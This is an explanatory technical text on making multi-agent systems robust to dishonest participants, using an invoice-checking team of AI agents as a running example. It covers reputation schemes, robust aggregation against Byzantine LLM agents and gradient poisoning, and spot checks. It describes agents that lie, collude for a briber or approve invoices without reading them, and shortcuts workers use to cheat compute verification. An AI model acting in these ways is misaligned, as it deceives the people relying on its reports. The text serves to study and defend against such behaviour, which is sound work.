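TRAVOS requires data on how jobs turned out. Where audits provide it, the company can also pay reporters according to the accuracy of their predictions, for instance with the Brier score. The company never learns about many customers' experiences, and paying reporters for agreeing with each other is a poor substitute for paying them for accuracy.

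An example from the lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) can be applied to agents. In the adapted example, half of the agents are strong and give a customer a good experience 85% of the time. The other half are weak and do so 45% of the time. A customer who has just had a bad experience should suspect a weak agent, but the chance that the next customer will have a good experience is still 54%. If customers are rewarded when their reports agree, the dissatisfied customer therefore has an incentive to report "good".

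The peer-prediction method corrects for this. A central program takes the customer's report, calculates how likely it makes each possible report from another customer, and pays the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other customer actually reports. After a bad experience, an honest report makes "good" 54% likely, and a false one makes it 71% likely. If the other customer is honest, the expected score is −0.69 for honesty and −0.76 for lying, so honesty pays better. (The program can add a constant so that nobody has to pay to report.)

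Customers are also in equilibrium if they all say "good" whatever happened, since none of them gains by being the only one to change. Loiseau considers this less likely, but colluding reporters could arrange it. The score also doesn't protect against a supplier that pays more for praise than the program pays for accuracy.

### EigenTrust

A trustor in a large network may know none of the reporters either. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addresses this problem for file-sharing networks, where some peers (the computers in the network) offered fake or damaged files. It proposes that a peer rely on reports from peers that have given it good files, then on reports from peers that have given those peers good files, and so on.

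Each peer i counts its good downloads from peer j, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then divides the result by the total over all peers, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Without this division, a malicious peer could give an accomplice a million points. Call the resulting value cᵢⱼ, and let C be the table of all these values. The list of every peer's score, t, then satisfies

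t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

The term Cᵀt scores each peer by adding up the trust that others give it, weighted by the others' own scores. The list p divides a total of 1 among peers that the designers trust in advance, and the number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much those peers count. A program can start with t = p and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing. This took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

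The scores also describe a random walk. A visitor at peer i usually moves to a peer that i trusts, choosing j with probability cᵢⱼ. With probability a, the visitor instead returns to a peer trusted in advance. A peer's score is the fraction of time the visitor spends there.

Consider four peers, A to D, who have nothing to do with the four invoice suppliers. A has had good files only from B and gives it all its trust. B gives 0.9 to A and, by mistake, 0.1 to C. C and D are colluding and rate only each other. If the designers trust A in advance and set a = 0.2, the scores are the solution of

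- t_A = 0.8 × 0.9 t_B + 0.2
- t_B = 0.8 t_A
- t_C = 0.8 (0.1 t_B + t_D)
- t_D = 0.8 t_C

Substituting the second equation into the first gives t_A = 0.2/0.424, or 0.47, and so t_B = 0.38. The other two equations give t_C = 0.08 and t_D = 0.07.

With a = 0, the visitor returns to A only from B. On each visit to B, it has a one-in-ten chance of going to C, after which it can never leave C and D. C and D therefore end up with all the trust because an honest peer made a single mistake.

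Raising a weakens the pair, whose combined share is 30% with a = 0.1, 15% with a = 0.2 and 3% with a = 0.5. But a higher value also makes the scores depend more on the designers' original choice of whom to trust and less on anyone's experience, so that choice has to be right. If the designers had divided their advance trust equally between A and C, the pair would hold 58% with a = 0.2 instead of 15%.

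Collusion still raises C's score a little, even when A is the only peer trusted in advance. C scored 0.08, but would have scored 0.03 by rating A instead of D.

### How EigenTrust performed against collusion

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network with about 60 good peers, including three trusted in advance. Good peers accidentally supplied a bad file 5% of the time. Malicious peers connected to the peers with the most connections and answered many queries, so they could do damage out of proportion to their number. Peers chose download sources at random, with probability proportional to each source's score, but kept a 10% chance of trying a peer with a score of zero.

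When 40% of the peers were malicious and praised each other, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The figure with EigenTrust was much the same when the malicious peers did not know each other in advance.

Malicious peers did more damage when they supplied some good files. In a network of 73 peers, 20 of them malicious, the damage was greatest when half of the malicious peers' files were good, and 28% of all downloads were then bad. Malicious peers also did well when some acted as spies, who supplied only good files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices who supplied only bad ones. For about 500 good uploads, the spies and their accomplices caused around 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for peers that mixed good and bad files. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of spying, because the network with spies had 40 malicious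 peers instead of 20.

The spies exploit the assumption that a peer that supplies good files also gives honest ratings. TRAVOS avoids that assumption by rating reporters on their reports. In the invoice team, agents 1 and 9 work for the same briber. Because agent 1 checks nearly every invoice carefully, EigenTrust would give it a high score and weight its praise of agent 9 heavily.

Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust works even when 70% of peers belong to a malicious group, but in those tests the program computed the scores correctly. In a real network, several peers calculate each score and take a majority vote, so a malicious group with more than 40% of the network could change the scores directly. EigenTrust also does not protect against a peer that sends a virus once in a hundred downloads, the file-sharing equivalent of an agent that cheats on one vendor's invoices.

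EigenTrust scores cannot replace the estimates in the previous section, because they add up to 1 over the whole network. Each of 1,000 equally good peers would score 0.001, and so would each of 1,000 equally bad peers if they all rated each other the same way. The coordinator can use the scores to choose between agents, but not to decide whether any agent is above 0.8. Always choosing the agent with the highest score is also unwise. In a simulation with 20 good peers, this sent more and more downloads to one peer, and that peer was different in each run. When the choice was random, in proportion to the scores, the busiest peer handled 8% of downloads.

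### Why distrust does not spread like trust

EigenTrust replaces negative ratings with zero, so it treats a peer that has sent ten bad files like one that nobody has met. Passing on warnings as well as praise would be useful, but the rule for passing on trust does not work for distrust. If the coordinator trusts agent 2's judgement and agent 2 trusts agent 6, the coordinator has some reason to trust agent 6. If the coordinator distrusts agent 1 and agent 1 distrusts agent 6, it is unclear what the coordinator should conclude about agent 6.

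*Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes two defensible ways to interpret agent 1's distrust of agent 6 when the coordinator distrusts agent 1. Agent 1 may have opposite aims to the coordinator, in which case the coordinator may be able to trust the agents that agent 1 distrusts. Or agent 1 may have poor judgement, and agent 6 may be so untrustworthy that even a poor judge can tell. A program that writes distrust as −1 and multiplies along a chain uses the first interpretation, since −1 × −1 = 1. This can have absurd results. If A trusts B, B trusts C and C distrusts A, multiplying along the chain implies that A distrusts itself.

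Researchers compared three ways of predicting trust and distrust, using data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and marked other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. The first ignored distrust. The second let distrust spread along chains as trust does. The third applied distrust for one step only, so that a user who distrusts someone also disregards that person's opinions. The data contained 841,372 judgements among 131,829 users, and 85% of the judgements were positive. The researchers tested each approach on 3,250 judgements, hiding one at a time and predicting it from the rest.

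The best of the 81 methods tested used one-step distrust and was wrong on 6.4% of the hidden judgements. Always guessing "trust" would have been wrong on about 15%. On a set with equal numbers of positive and negative judgements, where that guess would be wrong half the time, the best method was wrong on 14.7%. With the other settings unchanged, either ignoring distrust or letting it spread further raised the error rate to 18.0%.

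Spreading distrust sometimes did better than one-step distrust under another way of combining chains of different lengths. But in one version that followed only direct chains, spreading distrust was wrong on 36.5% of all judgements, far more than guessing "trust" every time, while one-step distrust was wrong on 11.9%.

The experiment predicted whether people would trust each other, not whether their trust was justified, and disputes between reviewers may not resemble faults in software. Still, one-step distrust seems a sensible default for the invoice team. If the coordinator distrusts agent 1 as a reporter, it should ignore agent 1's complaint about agent 6, and not treat the complaint as a reason to trust agent 6 more.

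### What fake names can do to a reputation score

C and D in the EigenTrust example could be the same person. A Sybil attacker can invent as many reporters as will raise their score, and *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation formula can resist this. A formula is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of who rates whom, so swapping two participants' names swaps their scores.

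A simple version of the argument is that an attacker can copy the whole network. For every honest participant he creates a fake one, and he makes the fakes rate each other exactly as the originals do. A symmetric formula must give each fake the same score as its original, so one of the attacker's names ties with the most trusted participant. Loiseau adds that the impossibility holds even if the attacker may create only one extra name. (A formula that ranks everyone equally would resist the attack, but it would be useless.)

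The result does not apply to formulas that measure trust from a particular starting point, because the attacker cannot copy that starting point. In EigenTrust, the advance trust sets the starting point. If the designers had instead divided it equally among all four peers, the formula would be symmetric. With a = 0.2, C and D would then hold 58% of the trust, or 86% if they added eight fake names. With A alone trusted in advance, they hold 15% however many names they add.

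A starting point is necessary but not enough, since C more than doubled its own score by trading praise with D, who may be a fake. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which formulas based on paths or flows resist fake names. One such formula treats trust as water that flows from the starting point through pipes, and each rating sets a pipe's capacity. C can receive at most the 0.1 that B gives it, however many accomplices it invents. According to Loiseau, this prevents an attacker from raising its score, but the attacker can still improve its rank, for example by withdrawing trust that a higher-ranked rival receives through it.

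The PathRank formula prevents both. It ranks participants by their shortest path from the starting point, and the shortest path to a higher-ranked rival cannot run through the attacker. Because PathRank ignores all other paths, a single mistaken rating by a well-placed participant can greatly affect the ranking.

The invoice company would naturally start from its own audit record. Another company would start from its own records and could score the same agents differently. A fraudster would then have no single public reputation to inflate, but a new company without any records would have to use someone else's starting point.

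### Reports from language-model agents

A simple average of the feedback in the public ERC-8004 agent registries is a symmetric score, so fake reviewers can inflate it. A company could instead count only feedback from reviewers linked to it by its own records. This would remove most of the fake praise but would probably leave most agents with no score, so the company would still need deposits and trial jobs.

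Language models also write reports in forms that are hard to combine. TRAVOS requires the number of successes and failures behind a rating, which the 1-to-5 scores in *When Agents Lie* do not include. The event counts in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* would suit TRAVOS better. Two companies could exchange such counts, along with the job numbers, and check each other's evidence for duplicates.

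Honest agents can also make the same mistakes. If agents 2, 6 and 9 run on the same model, they may all wrongly report that agent 10 was right. TRAVOS would discount their reports once audits had exposed enough of these mistakes. Until then, the coordinator should count their agreeing reports as closer to one report than to three.

The simulations of TRAVOS and EigenTrust used scripted participants whose lies followed fixed rules. A language model can tailor a false report to its reader, for example by adding a plausible account of an invoice that never existed. A discount based on later outcomes does not depend on how convincing a report sounds, as long as ordinary code calculates the discount and the model reading the reports cannot change it.

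## Combining contributions when some are wrong or hostile

The coordinator cannot tell from an agent's good record whether the agent is lying today. When its ten agents disagree, the coordinator still has to combine their answers into one result, and it can choose a rule that limits how much a few bad answers affect the result.

Suppose the company receives an invoice for a spare part it has never bought before. The coordinator asks all ten agents for a fair price and holds the invoice if the vendor charges more than one and a half times the combined estimate. Seven honest agents answer €20, 21, 21, 22, 22, 23 and 24. The other three work for the vendor and each answer €90.

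### Means, medians and trimmed means

The honest agents' mean is 21.86, so the coordinator should hold any invoice above about €33. The mean of all ten answers is 42.3, which raises the limit to €63. One hostile agent alone could have raised it as far by reporting a larger number, because a single report can move a mean by any amount.

The median is the middle answer, or the average of the two middle answers when the number of answers is even. Here it is 22.5. To get a trimmed mean, the coordinator discards the three lowest and three highest answers and averages the rest. That leaves 22, 22, 23 and 24, whose mean of 22.75 gives a price limit of about €34.

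| What the three hostile agents report | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 42.3 | 22.5 | 22.75 |
| 24 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.75 |
| 0 | 15.3 | 21 | 21 |

With at most three hostile agents, the trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest answers. A hostile answer above 24 would remain after trimming only if three other answers were at least as high, and those would also have to be hostile, making four hostile agents in total.

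Trimming doesn't remove the harm, though. If the hostile agents report 24 instead of 90, trimming discards the three lowest honest answers and keeps one of the 24s, so the trimmed mean is 22.75, against an honest mean of 21.86. In this case the plain mean, 22.5, is slightly closer to the honest one. The vendor can still overcharge by an extra €1.34, which is tolerable on one part but could add up over thousands of invoices.

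The coordinator has to trim at least as many answers from each end as there are hostile agents. If it removed only two from each end, one 90 would remain and the trimmed mean would be 33.7. Removing four from each end would leave the two middle answers, whose mean is the median, so the median is the most cautious trimmed mean.

Cautious rules lose precision when everyone is honest, because the answers they discard contain useful information. If errors follow a normal distribution, a large team using the median needs about 57% more agents to match the precision of the mean. For "pay" or "hold" verdicts, the median is a majority vote. None of these rules helps if most agents share the same mistake.

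### Answers with several parts

Taking a separate median for each part of an answer can produce nonsense. Suppose three agents divide the cost of an invoice among three departments, and each charges all of it to a different one. For each department, two agents propose zero and one proposes the full amount. The median is zero for all three departments, so none of the cost is assigned.

The geometric median avoids this by treating each answer as a point and finding the point with the smallest total distance to all the answers. Here, each department pays a third. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and in general it likewise tolerates bad answers as long as they make up less than half the total.

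*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) used the geometric median to choose among written answers, which a program cannot average. Several worker models answer a multiple-choice question, and evaluator models give each answer five scores for qualities such as factual accuracy and logic. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and selects the answer with the highest total, out of 100. In one test, hostile evaluators gave 100 to a hostile worker's answer and 0 to all the others. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer against six hostile evaluators but failed against seven.

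The published scores suggest that the geometric median improved only slightly on averaging. Plain averages would have chosen the same correct answer with up to five hostile evaluators, only one fewer than the geometric median tolerated. An evaluator can give at most 100 points, which already limits how far a hostile one can shift an average.

The hostile answer was also easy to spot, because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. The honest evaluators gave it 23 points on average, compared with 89 for the best answer. They gave 80 to another answer that was wrong but not hostile. If a hostile worker had submitted that one, a single hostile evaluator could have made it win, whether the system used averages or ordinary medians of the totals. A robust rule keeps each combined score near the honest scores, but that doesn't protect the ranking when honest evaluators give right and wrong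 answers similar scores.

### Language-model agents that negotiate a number

A team can also let the agents combine their contributions themselves by talking until they agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests this with a deliberately easy task. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and no agent has any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, the agents each propose a number with a reason, see one another's proposals, and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when about two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

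A program could solve this in one round when all the agents are honest, for example by having each adopt the lowest number. With language models as the agents and none of them hostile, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

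The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result.

The stopping rule explains some of this. With four hostile agents out of twelve, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. The instructions to honest agents were also inconsistent. One line required all agents to propose the same number, which a single hostile agent can prevent forever, while another required agreement only among honest agents.

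Stalling would usually harm the invoice company less than a wrong payment, since a late fee costs less than paying a false invoice. But the experiment cannot rule out that hostile agents could influence the outcome. A result would count as valid even if a hostile agent had persuaded the group to adopt whichever honest number suited it best. The hostile agents also had no reason to try this, because their goal was to prevent agreement.

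Anand and Pappas asked whether ordinary code could help. In their version, fifteen honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, also try to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Before each agent makes its next proposal, a program removes the f lowest and f highest proposals from the previous round and shows the agent the rest. The agent still chooses its own number.

Without the filter, success fell as the number of hostile agents rose. With it, the honest agents agreed in nearly 100% of runs, even with more hostile agents than the bound N ≥ 3f + 1 allows. This was possible because the hostile agents did not use the worst possible attack.

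The designer doesn't need to know the exact number of hostile agents either. In one test, the program always removed six proposals from each end, although the true number of hostile agents was smaller:

| Hostile agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even with no hostile agents. Removing twelve of fifteen proposals leaves a few from the middle, so every agent sees nearly the same numbers. That makes agreement easier without making the agreed number better.

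Each figure in the table comes from only ten runs, and the main comparison used 30 runs per setting. A method with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in all ten runs about one time in twenty. Trimming also handles the tested attack well. Some hostile agents had instructions to propose numbers near the top of the range and others near the bottom, and the instructions did not mention the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker proposing values inside the honest range could evade the filter, as the three agents reporting €24 did.

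### The cost of warning agents

In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, warning agents that some of their partners might be hostile hindered agreement when every agent was honest. Qwen3-14B agents reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it, and the warned groups took about twice as long to agree.

These figures probably overstate the harm a warning does compared with saying nothing. The paper describes the unwarned version as leaving out any mention of hostile agents, but the prompt in its appendix contains a statement that there are none and the instruction "trust them!" The figures therefore compare a warning with a promise of safety. The paper does not compare warned and unwarned groups when a hostile agent is present, so it does not measure the benefit that might justify the harm.

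*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) found a similar effect in a different game. Four agents each send the others a single word, then choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, any agent that chose the stag gets nothing. An agent that chooses the hare always gets 3 points.

In some runs, each agent could see the words of only two of the other three. All four agents chose the stag in 5% of rounds when the researchers told them about this restriction, and in every round when they were not told. The missing word did no harm by itself, so El Mir and colleagues suspect that the notice led agents to think about unseen players with unknown intentions.

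The silent version also left out the number of players, which matters for the size of the effect. When every agent could see every word, cooperation was 70% with the ordinary prompt and 100% with the shorter one, although neither prompt restricted anything. The change in wording can explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 70% to 5%.

The same game shows why ignoring the danger doesn't solve the problem. One agent always promised "stag" and then chose the hare. The other agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to the hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying for the stag. The models that gave up averaged 2.42 points per round, and those that persisted averaged 0.45. Neither response could restore cooperation, because it requires all four agents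 to choose the stag and any one of them can prevent it. Designers should avoid rules that let a single participant do this.

It may be better to put the protection in code, because a filter works whether or not the agents are suspicious. Anand and Pappas's honest agents were also warned that hostile agents might be present, and they still agreed in nearly every run once the filter was on. Since the models and prompts differ between the studies, this is only weak evidence that a filter can offset the drawbacks of a warning.

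### Stronger models

The models in the two number-agreement experiments are small by the standards of 2026. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on problems with known answers. Four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, alongside three hostile agents. The seven agents exchanged answers for six rounds using one of two methods.

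An earlier method relies on the confidence each sender reports. Hostile agents sent a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence. By the end, a majority of the honest agents had the right answer on 10% of the problems.

In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives from 0 to 1, instead of relying on what the senders claim. It discards up to F answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, then revises its answer after reading the rest. F is the designer's estimate of how many bad neighbours an agent may have. With F = 3, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of the problems.

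But before they exchanged any messages, the honest agents had answered every problem correctly. Discussion made them slightly less accurate with the better method and much less accurate with the other. If the four honest agents had kept their original answers, a majority vote of all seven would have been right every time, even though three hostile agents out of seven exceeds the Byzantine bound. The new method also needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, which is 91 calls per problem here, compared with 7 for independent answers.

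Discussion helps more when some agents are weak. In a test on 500 easier mathematics problems, a team had four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one, all running on small open models. When all the agents could message each other, the new method raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%.

The comparison between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because false confidence targets a particular weakness of the earlier method. Lee and colleagues did not test their own method against an attack designed for it, such as a polished proof with one hidden error. They warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. Checking a mathematical answer may also be easier than judging whether a price is fair. If the invoice agents discuss their verdicts, the coordinator should therefore keep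 each agent's first, independent verdict in case the discussion makes the verdicts worse.

### Combining updates in shared training

In an open training run, each contribution is a long list of numbers rather than a single price. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which can number in the billions. Usually, a central server sends the current parameters to all workers. Each worker runs the model on a sample of data and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the model's errors. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters and starts the next round.

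*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one hostile worker can control any such average, weighted or not, if it knows what the others will send. If nine honest workers send +1 for some parameter, the hostile worker can make the average −1 by sending −19, because (9 − 19)/10 = −1. It can do the same for every parameter at once.

Two or more colluding workers can defeat the seemingly safer rule of choosing the single gradient closest to all the others. In the earlier price example, suppose two hostile agents report 90 and the third reports 37. The two reports of 90 won't be chosen, but they move the mean of all ten reports to exactly 37. The rule then picks 37, because the report with the smallest total squared distance to the others is always the one nearest the mean.

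Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, prevents this by ignoring distant reports. It scores each of the n reported gradients by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the gradient with the lowest score. With ten reports and f = 3, each score depends on five neighbours. The report of 37 scores 1,071, while 21 and 22 tie for the lowest score, 7. Three attackers cannot protect one another by reporting the same number, because each has only two accomplices, so at least three of its five neighbours must be honest.

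Krum can still select a bad report that lies close to the honest ones. If the three hostile agents report 24, then 23 and 24 tie for the lowest score, so Krum may return the highest honest price. MultiKrum, a variant that averages several of the lowest-scoring reports, does better here. The average of the seven lowest-scoring reports is between 23.0 and 23.3, depending on how the program breaks ties. Krum and MultiKrum both give results further from the honest mean than the trimmed mean, which is 22.75.

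The proof that Krum works has demanding assumptions. The server must be reliable, n must be greater than 2f + 2, and the honest workers must draw their data independently from the same source. Their gradients must also be accurate enough. For ten workers and f = 3, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one must be less than about a ninth of the true gradient's length. Larger data samples reduce this distance, but the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best parameters, so the condition becomes harder to meet towards the end of training.

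Long gradients also make attacks harder to detect. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each number in an honest gradient varies by about 0.001 around the true value. The Euclidean distance between two honest gradients is then about 1.4. A hostile worker could send the true value for every parameter except one and shift that one by 1, a thousand times the normal variation. Its gradient would be no further from the honest ones than they are from each other.

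### Why honest participants with unusual data look hostile

Suppose ten hospitals train a model to read X-rays, and one of them is a children's hospital. Its gradients point in a different direction from the others' because children's bones look different from adults'. Krum would give them a high score and select another hospital's gradient round after round. Although no one has misbehaved, the model might never learn to read children's X-rays.

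Blanchard and colleagues list bias in how data is distributed among workers as a possible cause of Byzantine failures. That makes sense if every worker is supposed to have the same kind of data. But in federated learning, where organisations train a model together without sharing their data, differences in their data are often the reason for collaborating. *PIRATE* (2019), a proposal for secure training over mobile networks, notes that most robust combining rules assume identically distributed data.

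No rule for combining reports can always recover the honest workers' mean. Suppose that seven workers report 0 for a parameter and three report 1, and that up to three workers may be hostile. If the three reporting 1 are hostile, the honest mean is 0. If they are honest and three of those reporting 0 are hostile, the honest mean is 3/7. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases. If it returns 0, it may be ignoring three honest workers, and if it returns anything else, it may be letting three hostile workers change the result.

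Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) extend this to a general limit in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by its worst possible squared error divided by the variance of the honest reports. No rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − 2f). For ten workers and f = 3, that limit is 0.75, the same ratio as in the example above when the server returns 0. The unavoidable worst-case error therefore grows with the variance of the honest reports, so a hostile minority can do more harm when the honest workers' data differs more.

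One response is to make honest gradients more alike before combining them. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself, and then applies a rule such as Krum. A children's hospital's gradients can then influence the result by being included in other gradients' averages, but a gradient that is far from all the others still has little influence.

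By 2026, practitioners generally preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it trained models faster and resisted attacks better in several comparisons. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. For ten workers and f = 3, their formulas put MultiKrum's worst-case ratio between 3 and 7.8 when it averages seven gradients, and Krum's between 1.3 and 10.2. Because these ranges overlap, the theory does not yet show which rule is safer in the worst case. The paper's experiments examine how tight the bounds are, and do not test either rule in an open training run with strangers. A designer of such a run would be wise to use robust combining as one of several safeguards, including scoring contributions before using them.

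### Evidence from outside the messages

All these rules compare participants' reports with each other, so they fail when enough of the reports are false. Robots can sometimes get evidence from outside the reports. For example, a robot that receives a radio message can measure the directions from which the signal arrives. If messages from five supposedly separate robots arrive with nearly the same pattern of directions, they probably all come from one transmitter.

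*Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) shows how robots can use such evidence to agree on a number, for example a heading. With each message, a robot gets an observation between 0 and 1 of how trustworthy the sender seems. The observations can be unreliable, as long as they average more than 0.5 for legitimate senders and less than 0.5 for malicious ones. The robot subtracts 0.5 from each observation and keeps a running total for every neighbour. It trusts the neighbours whose total is zero or more, and repeatedly averages its own number with theirs.

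The legitimate robots then reach agreement with probability 1, however many malicious robots there are. Dolev's limit of half the network's connectivity does not apply, because his proof assumes that participants can rely only on messages. *How Physicality Enables Trust*, a 2023 survey, also stresses this contrast with classical results.

The running totals work because independent errors tend to cancel out. If legitimate senders average 0.6 and malicious ones 0.4, the probability of misjudging a particular neighbour after t observations is at most e^(−0.02t). This bound is 13.5% after 100 observations and 0.005% after 500.

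Agreement alone doesn't make the agreed number right. If the robots start averaging too soon, they will include some malicious values, and the effect on the result can be permanent. They therefore spend an initial period only observing. Yemini and colleagues' formula gives the number of observations per neighbour that makes the chance of any later misjudgement at most 1%:

| Legitimate robots | Malicious robots | Average observation, legitimate and malicious | Observations needed |
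|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 726 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 829 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 69 |

Increasing the number of malicious robots tenfold raises the number of observations needed by only 14%, whereas better sensors cut that number by a factor of ten. For these robots, the quality of the evidence therefore matters far more than the proportion that are honest.

A robot that has to avoid a collision may not have time for 726 observations. Ballotta and Yemini (2024) remove the waiting period in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*. Their robots start at once and weight the trust observations by their confidence in their judgement of their neighbours. The result still deviates from what the legitimate robots would have agreed on alone, but a suitable confidence setting can minimise the deviation. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based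 Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) develops this approach further.

The guarantee requires that legitimate robots can reach each other through other legitimate robots. It also requires the observations to be independent, which may be the weakest assumption. If a metal wall distorts a robot's signal in the same way every time, a thousand observations may be little better than one. The radio method can expose one transmitter posing as many robots, but not a lying robot with its own radio. To detect such a robot, the others need another kind of observation, such as a camera image that shows whether it is where it claims to be.

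The invoice company may have records that its agents and vendors cannot alter. If a scanner at the warehouse gate logged forty boxes and the invoice charges for sixty, the coordinator should hold the invoice even if all ten agents say "pay". The coordinator can also assess each agent by comparing its past verdicts with the log. The log would not show whether the price of the spare part is fair. For that, the company would need another source that the vendor does not control, such as a competitor's quote.

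## Checking work and rewarding those who do it

A robust average limits the harm a few bad contributions can do, but it gives nobody a reason to do the work. Agent 8, which approves every invoice without opening it, agrees with the honest majority whenever an invoice is in order. It collects the same fee as the agents that read the invoices. To stop this, the company has to check some of the work and make the fee depend on the result.

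### When a check is worth its cost

The company loses 4 when it relies on a wrong verdict. If an agent is wrong on 5% of invoices, a check that always finds the error saves 0.2 per invoice on average, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. If the agent is wrong on only 1%, the check saves 0.04. Well-founded trust therefore saves money by letting the company skip checks that would cost more than they save.

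The effort needed to check an answer depends on what the agent claims. If agent 2 answers "hold" because the company already paid the invoice on 3 March, the coordinator only has to look up one payment. A "pay" verdict is harder to check because it means that nothing on the invoice is wrong, and confirming that can take as long as the original job. The company can reduce this effort by asking agents to show their work, for example by matching each line of the invoice to a line of the purchase order.

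Some computations are also much easier to check than to perform. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the text exists, a checker can repeat the calculation for all the tokens at once, which is far faster than generating them.

Checking is a poor substitute for trust when the checker has the same weakness as the worker. Some errors also stay hidden for months, however much a company spends on checking.

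### How often to check

Suppose that an agent gains g by skipping the work on an invoice and loses L if it is caught. The coordinator checks a random share q of the invoices, and a check always exposes skipped work. An agent that skips the work then gains g and loses qL on average, so it is worse off if q is greater than g/L. With g = 1 and L = 10, the coordinator has to check more than 10% of the invoices.

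Raising the penalty to 100 would lower the required checking rate to 1%. But an agent cannot lose more than it has at stake, which is mainly its deposit and the future profit from its contract. A supplier that has no deposit and can return under a new name has almost nothing to lose, so even checking every invoice might not deter it.

Real checks also make mistakes. Let d be the chance that a check catches skipped work, and a the chance that it wrongly penalises honest work. An honest agent then loses qaL on average, while a shirker gains g and loses qdL. Honesty pays better if

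q > g/((d − a)L)

With d = 0.8 and a = 0.05, the required rate rises from 10% to 13.3%. At that rate, honest agents pay about 0.07 per invoice in undeserved penalties, which their fee has to cover. If (d − a)L is less than g, no rate of checking is enough.

Agent 8 is an example of this. Its automatic "pay" verdict is wrong on 5% of invoices, and an honest agent's verdict is wrong on 4%. If the coordinator penalises wrong verdicts on randomly chosen invoices, d − a is only 0.01, so q would have to exceed 10, but it cannot be more than 1.

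Planted invoices with known errors work much better. Agent 8 misses all of them, while the honest agent misses one in five, so d − a is 0.8 and the required rate is 12.5%. Some planted invoices must be correct, to catch agents that hold everything. The honest agent would still pay 0.25 per invoice in penalties, which might drive it away.

The coordinator can treat honest agents more fairly by judging several tests together. If it penalises only agents that miss at least five of ten planted errors, an honest agent has a 3.3% chance of a penalty. An agent that opens half its invoices has an 83% chance, and agent 8 is certain to receive one. This works only if agents cannot recognise the planted invoices.

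### Checking the computation in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used random checks on strangers' work. The 32-billion-parameter model learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Volunteers' computers generated the attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and a cluster run by the company Prime Intellect used them to update the model.

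A worker could save money in several ways, and the validators looked for each of them:

| Shortcut | Check |
|---|---|
| Run a smaller or altered model | The worker submits compact fingerprints of the model's internal state, and a validator recomputes them |
| Write with a small model, then run the large one over the text to get valid fingerprints | The large model gives too many of the chosen tokens a very low probability |
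| Stop writing early | The text must reach the maximum length, or the model must have given the end marker a probability above 0.1 |
| Choose easy problems | A formula based on the worker's address, the training step and its earlier submissions selects the problems |

Producing the fingerprints slowed workers by only about 1%, and a validator could check them up to 100 times faster than the worker wrote the text. Validators saved more time by checking only a random sample. Workers had to submit everything before they knew what the validators would check, so they had a reason to do all of it properly. If a file failed a check, the system penalised the worker and removed it from the pool.

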